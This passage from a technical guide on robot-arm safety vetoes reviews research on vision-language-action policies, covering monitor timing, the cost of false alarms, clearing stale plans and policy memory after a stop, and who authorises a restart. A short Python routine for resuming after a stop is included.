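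The guidance is also unsuitable after a safety veto. It steers the new chunk to make up planned progress that the robot didn't make. If a judge has just braked the arm, that missing progress is the motion it vetoed, so the guidance would steer the new chunk back towards it. This follows from the formula, but Pan and colleagues did not test safety vetoes. A client that uses this method should turn the guidance off for the first chunk after a safety veto.

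### Why an ordinary replan may repeat the vetoed motion

After a veto, the policy receives nearly the same input as before, because the arm is in almost the same place, the instruction is unchanged, and the images may differ only by the hazard. If the hazard is outside the camera's view, or the policy never learned to avoid such hazards, it will probably propose much the same motion again. The robot carrying metal past a battery got stuck this way when its filter held it still after each rejected action.

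Pan and colleagues describe the same problem after a failed grasp, where ordinary replanning can leave the robot stuck in the state that caused the interruption. If the client uses real-time chunking and still passes on the vetoed actions, the policy is more likely to repeat them because the new chunk is steered toward them.

Each new chunk starts from different random noise, so trying again sometimes works, but not reliably. If each chunk has a 90% chance of crossing the forbidden area, the chance that five independent attempts all cross it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 232 ms per call, those attempts take more than a second.

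### What happens when the scene changes mid-motion

If the policy can see the change, replanning has a better chance. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, tested how well ten published policies cope with this. The benchmark uses CALVIN, a simulator in which an arm carries out chains of five instructions, such as moving a block or closing a drawer. Each test case introduces one change during one instruction and compares three runs, which are identical until that instruction begins:

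| Run | When the change happens | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Base | never | 69.9% |
| Pre | before the instruction begins | 60.5% |
| Mid | while the arm is moving, usually just before the grasp | 63.0% |

The third run makes it possible to separate two effects:

$$\text{Mid} - \text{Base} = (\text{Pre} - \text{Base}) + (\text{Mid} - \text{Pre})$$

The first bracket is the cost of working in the changed scene. The second is the effect of the change arriving mid-motion.

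Pakdamansavoji set the main hypotheses before running 1,526 held-out cases per policy. The success rates in the table cover the 1,377 cases that changed the scene or the robot's view of it. The others pushed the arm or made the gripper lose its block. All ten policies' success rates fell after a change, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. These averages understate the harm because they include cases where the change never took effect. It took effect in only 45 to 81% of each policy's cases.

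The effect of timing depended on the kind of change. When a change affected only what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, image noise or different lighting, the policies' success rate was 5.4 points higher if the change arrived mid-motion than if it was there from the start. For physical changes, such as a moved object, an obstacle in the path or a push on the arm, the difference was −0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to +0.9), so the tests detected no effect of timing, though a small one is possible.

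To find out why a late change to the view did less harm, Pakdamansavoji repeated those cases with two variations. In one, the program discarded the queued actions when the view changed. In the other, it also moved the arm back to where it had been when the instruction began and reset the policy's memory to match. The table shows the drop in percentage points under each variation for the six policies that execute more than one action per chunk.

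| Policy | Actions executed per chunk | Cost of flushing | Cost of rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 20 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | 5.1 | 20.4 |
| UniVLA | 12 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| FLOWER | 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| MoDE | 10 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| π0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

Rewinding reduced success for all ten policies, including the four that execute only one action at a time. An arm already partway through its motion has less left to do while relying on a bad image, and rewinding undoes that progress. Flushing clearly hurt only X-VLA and FLOWER. X-VLA lost about three quarters of its benefit because its queued actions came from a clean image, and flushing them made it plan from a corrupted one.

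Flushing the queue at every anomaly can therefore reduce task success when the fault is in the camera. Flushing and stopping may still be right near people.

The evidence on flushing is much weaker for physical changes. Smaller exploratory tests of X-VLA, FLOWER and MoDE, with 67 to 79 cases each, found no clear effect. In another test with FLOWER, a flush at the exact moment of the change recovered about a quarter of the lost success, but the estimate is very uncertain.

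Old plans explain only some of the failures after an object moved. When the target block jumped to a new place, the arm usually turned towards it within a few steps, even in runs that later failed. The arm passed through the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failures. LIBERO-MAX (2026), the benchmark that CALVIN-MAX builds on, supports this. The fourteen policies tested on it lost 11 to 26 points when the scene changed just before the grasp, and Pakdamansavoji reports that observing the scene more often did not remove the loss. Very frequent replanning can lower success even when nothing changes. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, replanning at every step cut π0.5's success on LIBERO-10 from 92.0% to 69.5%.

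A change during one instruction can also affect the next. When a policy completed the first instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one after the change. The drop was about the same when the change had been there from the start, so the changed scene probably matters more than the interruption.

These results apply to vetoes only indirectly. No judge intervened in the tests, the arm never had to brake for a person, and success did not depend on avoiding contact. The obstacle, a small cube or post, lowered the policies' scores by 2 to 21 points. CALVIN-MAX shows that policies can often finish a task after a change mid-motion, and that flushing the queue did no clear harm to most of those tested. It doesn't show whether the replacement chunk would avoid whatever caused a veto.

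### Changing the instruction

One way to tell the policy about a veto is to change its instruction. If a hand is blocking the way to a bowl, the client could ask the robot to put the cup down on the near side of the table. SwitchVLA (2025) and ReSteer (2026) study how a policy can switch to a new instruction during a task. SwitchVLA accounts for how the current task is going when it switches. ReSteer measures and improves how readily a multitask policy can switch between tasks.

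Pakdamansavoji tried such switches in an exploratory test with all ten policies. Each new instruction named a different task that was possible in the same scene. When the policies had the new instruction from the start, they completed it in 77 to 100% of cases. When it arrived mid-motion, their success rate was 9.4 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 16.4. Six policies stayed within 9 points of their rate with the instruction given from the start, and the other four lost 14 to 25. Each policy had 13 to 29 usable cases, so the individual losses are statistically uncertain.

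The policies rarely ignored the new instruction. Of the 38 failures after a late switch, only four ended with the robot completing the old task instead. Queued old actions can't fully explain the losses either, because two of the four policies with the largest losses request a new action at every step. The arm's position may matter more, since the arm has been moving towards the wrong object.

A new task instruction, like an instruction to stop, takes effect only in the next chunk, so after a veto the client should flush the queue and bring the arm to rest before sending it.

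A new instruction is more likely to work if it names another task the robot has practised than if it is a prohibition such as "don't go near the hand", which may never have appeared in the policy's training data. CALVIN-MAX replaced one familiar task with another and did not test prohibitions. Whatever the instruction, the judge still has to check the resulting motion.

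## Deciding whether a late veto still helps

The point of no return is the last moment at which an intervention can start and still prevent the harm. It depends on the intervention as well as the scene. A robot that has only lifted a mug of water can still set it down, but it can't take back water that has already left the mug. A veto is in time only if all the delays in the earlier time budget have passed before the point of no return for the response the client will use.

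### One pour along a single chunk

Suppose a robot is tilting a mug of water and someone slides a laptop underneath. The chunk has 50 actions of 20 ms each, and the wrist turns at a steady 1 rad/s. The water reaches the rim after 600 ms, at action 30, when the mug has tilted 34 degrees. These timings are illustrative, and the braking limits are the ones used earlier for the Franka arm.

A stop takes 125 ms, during which the wrist turns as far as it normally does in about 63 ms. The client may need another 20 ms to read the veto, so the veto has to arrive by about 515 ms to prevent a spill.

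Slowing down only postpones the spill, which helps if it gives a slower check time to finish. Suppose a vision-language model returns its result at 750 ms. At full speed, the water is already spilling by then. If the client receives a command by about 335 ms to halve the speed, the water doesn't reach the rim until about 810 ms, and a veto from the model can still stop the wrist in time.

Reversing means turning the mug upright again. The wrist has to stop before it can turn back, so reversing has the same deadline as stopping, but the two responses have very different effects after that deadline.

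| Response | Latest order that prevents a spill | Effect once water is running |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to half speed | 335 ms, if a stop order follows at 750 ms | the mug tilts further, but more slowly |
| Stop and hold | 515 ms | the mug stays tilted and may keep pouring |
| Turn the mug upright | 515 ms | less water spills |

A client that can only hold still may therefore prolong the spill. Sloshing water would bring all these deadlines forward.

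### HazardArena's gate before the hazardous step

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated tasks that need the same movements but differ in whether they are dangerous, such as pouring water into a container or onto a laptop. It also marks when the robot reaches the position just before the irreversible effect. For pouring, this is when the vessel is above the laptop and close to it horizontally.

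The team trained policies only on the safe versions, then tested them on both. In the dangerous pouring task, π0 reached the marked position in 42% of attempts and completed the spill in 18%. For pushing an object into a power outlet, the figures were 80% and 44%. Many incomplete attempts failed because of a poor grasp or a slip, so a low rate of completed harm doesn't show that a policy detects danger. At the marked position, the robot can still avoid harm, for example by withdrawing an upright mug from above a laptop.

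The team's wrapper adds a judge to an existing policy without retraining it. The judge is a vision-language model that takes the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, and outputs "allow" or "freeze". During the run, the wrapper queries the judge to check whether the next step is safe in the current scene. If the output is "freeze", the wrapper replaces the policy's action with a command to hold still. It uses the judge mainly before the marked position because later interventions can be physically unstable.

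A slow judge limits which dangers the gate can catch. If a call to the judge took three seconds and the robot kept moving, the robot would run 150 actions of 20 ms each before the verdict arrived. The gate could still catch a dangerous instruction, but it could not respond in time to a laptop that someone slides under the mug during the pour. The hold command can also open the gripper, which would drop a mug held over a laptop.

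The judge reduced completed hazards on several tasks. It caught electrical and privacy hazards well but missed every property hazard, such as throwing a gold ring in the bin. False alarms were most common in fire-related scenes. A version with handwritten rules blocked every hazard, which was expected because Chen and colleagues had written the rules for those same tasks.

### Trying several responses from the same moment

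Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how the point of no return changes with the response. They ran two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated LIBERO tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy at every chunk boundary, which came every eight or ten actions. They then restored the saved states and tried two responses from each:

- **Continue:** the policy carries on as before.
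- **Recover:** the arm follows a fixed script, then returns control to the policy. It freezes, in some cases lowers and opens the gripper, and then retracts. This takes 20 or 30 steps.

They ran each response at least four times per state with small random disturbances, and up to 16 times where the result was close. They calculated the cost of a third response, stopping and resetting the task, without simulating it.

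Let Q(t, a) be the probability that response a, started at step t, completes the task before the original time limit. The recoverability horizon is

$$T_{\text{rec}} = \max\{\,t : \max_a Q(t,a) \ge \tau\,\}$$

With τ = 0.5, this is the last saved moment from which the best available response succeeds at least half the time. Some failed runs have no such moment. The table shows how many failed runs have one under each response.

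| Policy | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate added noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with strong added noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

For ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, the script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures. In the 13 runs that were recoverable both with the script and by continuing, the script moved the horizon a median of 40 steps later. But 32 of the 66 failures had no recoverable moment under either response, so even the earliest alarm would not have helped. With the noisy policies, the script was worse than continuing, so a client needs evidence that its recovery motion works with its own policy.

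The chance of recovery doesn't always fall steadily. In eight of 20 failures checked more closely, the script's success rate fell and later rose again. A response that fails now may work a moment later, for example once the gripper is no longer above a bowl. The method saves states only at chunk boundaries, so it can't locate a point of no return within a chunk.

### Three ways to score a warning's timing

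Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, set the deadline by testing repairs. While a chunk runs, their system predicts how the camera images should change if the planned actions work. If the real images differ too much, the VLA rewrites the rest of the chunk. The researchers define the irreversibility time as the moment after which none of the rewrites they tested can save the task. An alarm is timely if

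$$t_{\text{onset}} \le t_{\text{alarm}} \quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{alarm}} + d < t_{\text{irrev}}$$

Here, t_onset is when the disturbance begins and d is the inference delay, three control periods of 100 ms. Under the rule, an alarm does not count if it comes before the deadline but too late for the new actions to start.

In simulation, 77.9% of disturbed runs had a timely alarm, and 4.8% of normal runs had a false one. A timely alarm often didn't save the task. A single rewrite rescued 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. Waiting for the next regular policy call rescued only 7.4%. These chunks last five seconds, so the wait can be long.

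Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, searched for the last useful emergency stop. Their robot arm carried objects on a flat tray at full speed. Whenever an object fell off, the researchers replayed the motion with a stop at different times, halving the search interval after each try, until they found the latest stop that kept the object on the tray. They did this in simulation and on a real arm. An alarm after that moment counts as a false positive, even though the failure was real. For alarms before it, they calculate

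$$\eta = \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{t_{\text{stop}}}$$

where t_stop is the time of the latest useful stop and 1 is the best score. In the real-world tests, one version of their detector reached 94% precision, 98.5% recall and an average η of 0.93.

This ratio is highest when the stop comes at the last useful moment. If the latest useful stop is at 0.8 seconds, an η of 0.93 leaves 56 ms, less than two frames of the team's cameras, for any remaining delay in computing and sending the stop. The search also assumes that if one stop is too late, every later stop is too. Success rates in RESCUE rise and fall, which suggests that this assumption is worth testing.

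*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how early a detector warns of failure. It records the alarm time as a share of the episode, counting a missed failure as 1, and averages this over all failed runs. The timing score is the area under the curve when this average is plotted against precision for different alarm thresholds, and lower is better. In a real cup task, two detectors had nearly equal precision-recall scores of 0.98 and 0.97, but timing scores of 0.42 and 0.28. Nobody has to mark a point of failure, which the team considers arbitrary when a robot may retry. But with no deadline, the score can't show whether a warning came in time to help.

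Suppose a ten-second run goes wrong at 2.0 seconds and the last effective intervention starts at 3.0 seconds. The three methods would score the same alarm very differently:

| Alarm | CheckVLA, with a 0.3 s inference delay | PREFAIL | VLA-FAIL, detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | timely, 0.6 s to spare | valid, η = 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 2.9 s | too late | valid, η = 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 3.5 s | too late | false positive | 0.35 |

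CheckVLA's rule is the most useful for judging a veto because it includes d, the delay before the response begins. If the response is a stop, d should instead cover the delay in sending the veto and the wait inside the chunk.

### What a false alarm costs

An alarm can arrive in time and still do more harm than good if the monitor also interrupts many successful runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford when every alarm leads to a stop, a reset and a new attempt. The break-even rate, as a share of otherwise successful runs, is

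$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\rho\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C_{\text{never}}}$$

The table gives the values for OpenVLA-OFT with a monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has stopped making progress. Losses are measured in resets, and a typical successful run has a loss of 0.1 resets.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of runs that fail | 13.72% |
| ρ | share of failures that the monitor catches | 87.9% |
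| c | cost of one time step | 0.1/97 |
| T_f | length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t_d | average time of a correct alarm | step 133 |
| t_fa | average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| T_s | average length those falsely stopped runs would have had | 116 steps |
| C_never | average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.2972 |

In 1,000 runs, the monitor catches about 121 of 137 failures and saves 87 steps on each, equivalent to about 10.8 resets in total. Each false alarm uses up the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, so the monitor breaks even at 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successful runs, or 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which use up the equivalent of 78 resets, far more than the 10.8 saved.

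With this policy, even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would stop helping if it raised false alarms in more than 2.8 to 3.3% of successful runs. Across the study's monitors and test sets, five standard measures of detection and timing, including the one from VLA-FAIL, were favourable in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when the researchers compared costs, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

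False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. When alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the cost added by the monitors fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Monitors are also more useful when failures are common. In one test where 34% of runs failed, a monitor did reduce the total cost.

### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Waiting gives a judge more evidence but leaves the robot less time. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, and r the chance that a response started now would still prevent the harm. If the harm would cost L and a false alarm costs C, acting is worthwhile when

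$$q\,r\,L > (1-q)\,C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{C}{C + rL}$$

Suppose ruining the laptop is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. If a stop is certain to work, the client should stop when the danger is more than about 1% likely. If a stop has only a 5% chance of working, the client should stop when the danger is more than about 17% likely. In the pouring example, r, the chance that a stop works, drops from nearly 1 to 0 within a few actions around 515 ms, so a judgment that is still uncertain at 450 ms should usually lead to a stop.

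VLA-FAIL sounds an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. The first score measures how far the policy's internal features are from those seen in training, which gives early but less accurate warnings than the second. The second measures how much successive chunks disagree, averaged over time because a single change of plan is often harmless.

A detector can use more evidence without raising alarms later. CheckVLA caught 77.9% of disturbances in time when it combined several observations and 66.1% when it used only the latest one, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. A brief contact or a blocked view can make a single observation look alarming, so a detector that combines several can probably use a lower threshold without stopping the robot each time this happens.

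The client can also slow down on weak evidence and save the full stop for stronger evidence. Shangguan and colleagues reduced their arm's speed in proportion to the predicted risk. In one example, the object originally fell 0.86 seconds into a planned 1.2-second motion. With this method, the arm finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

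### A failed task is not an injury

The break-even rates from RESCUE apply to failures that only waste time. All 262 failures in the study were runs that reached the 220-step limit, and the simulation did not account for damage. If each failure also broke something worth ten resets, and half the correct alarms came early enough to prevent the damage, the same formula would give a break-even rate of about 25% instead of 1%. The same monitor, which raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs, would then be worth using.

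None of these studies measured injuries. CheckVLA, VLA-FAIL and RESCUE count failed tasks, PREFAIL counts fallen objects, and HazardArena counts dangerous outcomes in simulation. Seligmann and colleagues write that safety around people cannot depend on their detector alone. CheckVLA's statistical guarantee limits unnecessary first interventions in normal runs, but not missed dangers.

An engineer should therefore use the required distance and stopping time, not a break-even rate, to decide how readily a robot stops for a person. If the robot then stops too often, a better sensor or a slower arm can reduce false alarms without making the robot less likely to detect someone.

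A veto to protect a person is also worth carrying out even when contact is unavoidable. Halving an arm's speed before impact cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so slowing a moving mass of 2 kg from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s reduces the energy from 0.25 to about 0.06 joules. The client should therefore never discard such a veto as too late. If the arm is already pressing on someone, however, it needs to release the pressure instead of holding still.

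## Resuming after a stop

When an arm comes to rest after a veto, its software still holds data from before the stop. Emptying the action queue removes only some of it. The client has to clear or renew five things before the arm moves again:

| Left over from before the stop | What can go wrong at restart | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Action queue | the arm continues the vetoed motion | empty it, along with any trajectory the controller holds |
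| Inference in progress | a chunk based on an old image refills the queue | discard that chunk by its version number |
| Reference for joining chunks | the old plan pulls on the new chunk | pass no old actions if the arm is at rest |
| The policy's memory | the policy counts the pause as work done | leave the pause out of the stored images and the clock |
| The judge's verdict | it describes a scene that has since changed | get a new one from data recorded after standstill |

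### How real-time chunking resumes the old motion

In Black and colleagues' published loop, `A_cur` holds the current chunk and `t` counts the actions taken from it. When inference starts, the loop saves that count as `s` and copies the remaining actions into `A_prev`. When the new chunk replaces `A_cur`, the loop subtracts `s` from `t`, which normally leaves `t` at 6.

Suppose a veto arrives two actions after inference starts, and the client stops requesting actions. The count stays at 27, so `t` becomes 2 when the new chunk arrives. At restart, the arm first executes actions 2 to 5 of that chunk, which belong to the frozen prefix and closely match the vetoed plan. The old plan's influence decreases from action 6 and reaches zero at action 25.

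The loop takes no new observation until `t` reaches 25 again, 23 actions after the restart. The resulting chunk takes another six periods to arrive. The arm therefore moves for 29 actions, or 580 ms, using an image taken before the stop, even if the stop lasted ten minutes. At half a metre per second, it covers 29 cm in that time.

Replacing `A_cur` with a new chunk isn't enough if the client still passes `A_prev` to the policy, because the correction pulls the new chunk towards the old plan. Suppose the old plan moved the gripper 1 cm closer to a hand with every action. The new image shows the hand, and the policy's estimate Â¹ keeps the gripper still. The difference between `A_prev` and Â¹ then grows by 1 cm from one action to the next, and the correction pushes the new chunk towards the hand at every denoising step.

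In Hugging Face's sample loop, a client that passes no leftover actions for the first chunk after a stop should also set `inference_delay` to zero. The arm stands still while the policy computes, so skipping the usual six actions would send it straight to the target for 120 ms into the new path.

### Policies that count a pause as progress

Unlike policies that receive only the current observation, some newer ones have a memory of the whole episode, and a pause can mislead them.

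*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) tested this on two simulated counting tasks. In one, the robot had to pick up and place a cube up to five times and then press a button. In the other, it had to swing a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times. The main policy was a version of π0.5 with a memory of 32 timestamped images spaced evenly over the episode. The researchers stopped the robot during the task without changing the scene. In some runs, they also hid the stop from the policy's memory by leaving out images taken during the stop and pausing the memory's clock. The table gives successes out of 50 episodes.

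| Interruption | Pick and place | Swing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Two pauses of 0.5 s | 43 | 45 |
| Two pauses of 1.5 s | 24 | 21 |
| Two pauses of 5 s | 16 | 10 |
| The same 5 s pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |
| Short stops at random times | 20 | 17 |
| The same short stops, hidden from memory | 46 | 45 |

Pauses began to cause failures at a length somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, which is shorter than many safety stops. The random stops lasted 0.25 to 2 seconds each and totaled about eight seconds per episode, similar to what a cautious judge might cause. In almost all the failures after 5-second pauses, the robot pressed the button too early. No episode with these pauses succeeded when the task required two or more repetitions.

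The policy had learned to use elapsed time as a shortcut for counting repetitions. The demonstrations ran at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy in the first task and 80% in the second. When the researchers made the memory's clock run 1.5 times as fast, without any pause, successes in the first task fell from 47 to 18, and the robot pressed too early in every failure. When the clock ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions.

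Even when a policy was trained without time stamps, pausing it cut its successes from 42 to 21 in the first task and from 47 to 14 in the second, because images of the pause still took up space in its memory. Training with artificial pauses didn't help, and it made the policy worse at counting.

Zhang and An propose a memory that advances with events instead of time. If the robot and the scene return to an earlier state without the robot making or breaking contact in between, the memory keeps just one image of that stretch. This at least doubled success under 5-second pauses without retraining. However, the method sometimes mistook a real repetition for a pause, and it recovered little of the success lost to short random stops. It also relied on information from the simulator that a real robot would have to estimate.

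A client that carries out a veto has an easier remedy, because it has a record of when the stop began and ended. It can keep the stop out of the memory, as the researchers did, but it must leave out both the images and the elapsed time. When the researchers left out the images but still counted the time, the stop harmed performance on the first task as much as when they left out neither.

The client should start hiding images from the policy when braking begins, rather than when the arm has stopped. In the swing task, a retrained version of the policy succeeded 48 times without pauses and 38 times with pauses hidden from it, but only 27 times when its memory kept the images of the arm settling. If someone moves an object during the stop, the first image after the stop should go into the memory.

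### Leaving speed out of the observations

A policy can also be sensitive to a stop if its input includes the arm's speed. Demonstrations rarely show an arm standing still halfway to a cup, so zero speed at that point may be out of distribution.

Römer and colleagues avoided this with PACS, which brakes along the chunk's path. Their real-robot policies received camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so the input from an arm stopped halfway to the cup is nearly the same as from one moving through that position.

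Leaving velocity out of a policy's inputs doesn't help if the policy can infer it from the others. In one set of simulations, the policy received object and gripper positions from the last two time steps, and two identical gripper positions indicate that the arm is still. A memory of past images shows the same thing over a longer period. An engineer therefore needs to check whether any of the policy's inputs contain information about velocity.

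### Going back to an earlier state

Clearing old data doesn't help if the arm has stopped somewhere the policy can't continue from, such as beside a cup it has just knocked over. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) moves the arm back to an earlier state before restarting. It uses the chunking policy by Zhao and colleagues and a flow-matching version of it, rather than a VLA.

Before the robot runs, a vision-language model searches the demonstration videos for good checkpoints to resume from, such as just after a grasp. The system stores the policy's internal features for a typical example of each checkpoint. During a run, it tracks how closely the current features match the stored ones. Once the match with a checkpoint has peaked and not improved for one second, the system sets that checkpoint as the place to return to.

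To detect failures, the system compares each new chunk Ã with the plan Â from one step earlier:

$$\text{TIDE}_t = \frac{1}{TD}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(\hat A_{t-1,i,j} - \tilde A_{t,i,j}\right)^2$$

T is the number of overlapping actions and D is the number of values in each action. A high score means the policy's planned actions have changed abruptly. The threshold is the 99.9th percentile of scores across all time steps in ten successful runs. When the score exceeds the threshold, the arm moves directly to the joint positions recorded at the checkpoint. The client then clears the overlapping chunks and the action queue, and the policy starts afresh.

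The team tested this on a real two-armed robot, running each of six tasks 20 times per condition. In the disturbed runs, an operator interfered until part of the task failed, for example by reopening a drawer.

| Method | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Same detector, but reversing only until the score drops | 66.7% | 20.8% |
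| Another detector with the same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |

Where the arm returned to mattered much more than which detector it used. If the arm reversed only until the warning cleared, it was still on the path that had led to the failure.

The detector may work less well with real-time chunking, which pulls each new chunk towards the old one and so hides some of the disagreement between them. It would also react more slowly with a VLA that computes only two chunks a second than with the team's policy, which produced a new chunk at every step.

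Reversing can itself be unsafe. In these tests, nothing stood between the arm and its checkpoints. For cluttered spaces, Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the path the arm has just taken or using a motion planner. But someone may have since reached into that path, perhaps to help when the arm stopped.

Returning to a checkpoint also restores the arm's position but not the scene. If the checkpoint comes just after the arm grasped a cup and the cup has since fallen, the arm returns with an empty gripper. If the command recorded at the checkpoint opens the gripper, the arm may drop what it is holding. The team leaves it to future work to check the scene before the arm returns. Even a safe return can undo progress, as in CALVIN-MAX, where rewinding the arm after a change in the camera view lowered success for all ten policies.

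The client should treat the arm's return as a new motion that needs its own check and permission. After a stop to protect a person, the arm should stay where it is until a person or a system has confirmed that the way back is clear, unless the arm has to move to release a trapped hand.

### Policies that start without a valid instruction

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that deleting a stopped robot's instruction doesn't keep it still. They ran each of six trained policies from 200 starting positions in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. They counted a robot as holding still only if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting point, touched nothing and completed no task.

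When given an empty instruction, all six policies moved the arm in every episode. Five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5 to 94.0% of episodes, and π0.5 had the highest rate.

The researchers also gave two versions of the policy GR00T N1.7 impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". Both versions moved the robot every time, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. When the instruction named a different task that was possible, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. The instruction therefore determined which task the robot did, but an impossible instruction did not stop it from moving.

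The team examined four ways to prevent such starts:

- **An interlock that blocks motion when there is no instruction.** The researchers estimated its effect from their recorded runs. It would prevent all the unwanted tasks that followed an empty instruction, but any text gets past it. With "do something" and "xxx", π0.5 still completed a task in 180 and 173 of 200 episodes.
- **A prompt.** Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never kept any of the six policies still. It also cut SmolVLA's success on real tasks from 75.5% to 1.0%.
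- **A comparison of chunks.** This gate computes one chunk with the instruction and one without, and holds the arm if they are nearly the same. With empty, vague or nonsense instructions, it kept five policies still in 96 to 100% of episodes. With π0.5, it let 34% of the "xxx" episodes through and blocked 22% of the valid instructions.
- **No-action fine-tuning.** The researchers retrained GR00T N1.7 with 15% of the instructions replaced by empty, vague or random text and a command to hold still. On such text, the policy then completed no tasks and touched almost nothing. But the arm often drifted, and the share of episodes in which it held still ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the training run and the text. If an instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot always moved and completed a task in 66 to 70% of episodes.

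The gate is also poorly suited to restarts. It makes its comparison only at the start of an episode, when chunks for different instructions differ most, so it might work less well halfway through a task. Its hold command also opens the gripper, so the robot would drop anything it was carrying.

These simulations used a single kitchen layout and no dangerous tasks, but they are strong evidence against relying on the policy to wait. Jang and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of waiting has to come from outside the policy. An instruction still in the client after a stop shows only that someone wanted the task before the hazard appeared.

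### Who or what should authorise the restart

The policy should never authorise its own restart. The lack of an alarm from a judge isn't enough to authorise one either, because the judge may have failed or may not measure the hazard. None of these teams compared ways of authorising a restart near people, so the following rules are recommendations based on how the stops and failures work.

| Reason for the stop | Who or what authorises the restart | Evidence, all from after the stop |
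|---|---|---|
| Someone came too close, and sensors cover everyone in reach | the safety check that stopped the arm, automatically | the next motion, followed by a stop, passes the check |
| An object moved or the task went wrong | the judge that issued the veto | a new image, and a new chunk that the judge approves |
| A judge, camera or server failed | an operator who has fixed the fault | current images and heartbeats, and a successful test stop |
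| The arm touched someone, a protective stop triggered, or someone pressed the stop button | a person who can see the whole workspace | nobody is trapped or within reach, and the load is secure |

PACS follows the rule in the first row, since the arm resumes only when a new check passes. If a shelf could hide someone from the sensors, a person has to authorise the restart instead. If the arm stopped for several reasons, each needs its own clearance. For example, an operator's permission shouldn't override a sensor that still detects a hand.

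The permission should apply only to the stop that the person or judge has assessed. The version numbers from the earlier program can ensure this:

```
def resume(permission):
    with lock:
        if permission.version != version: return
        memory.remove_stop()             # images and elapsed time
        obs = latest_observation()
    chunk = policy(obs, None)            # no leftover actions
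    if not judges_approve(chunk, latest_observation()): return
    with lock:
        if permission.version == version:
            queue.merge(chunk)           # starts at action 0
            stopped = False
```

The arm stays at rest while the policy computes the chunk and the judges check it. The judges use a newer observation than the policy did, because a hand may have appeared in the meantime. The program doesn't hold the lock during either step, so a new veto can cancel the permission immediately.

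For this to work, the judges must keep issuing vetoes while the arm is stopped. An engineer can test it by giving permission to resume, triggering another veto before the first new action, and checking that the arm does not move.
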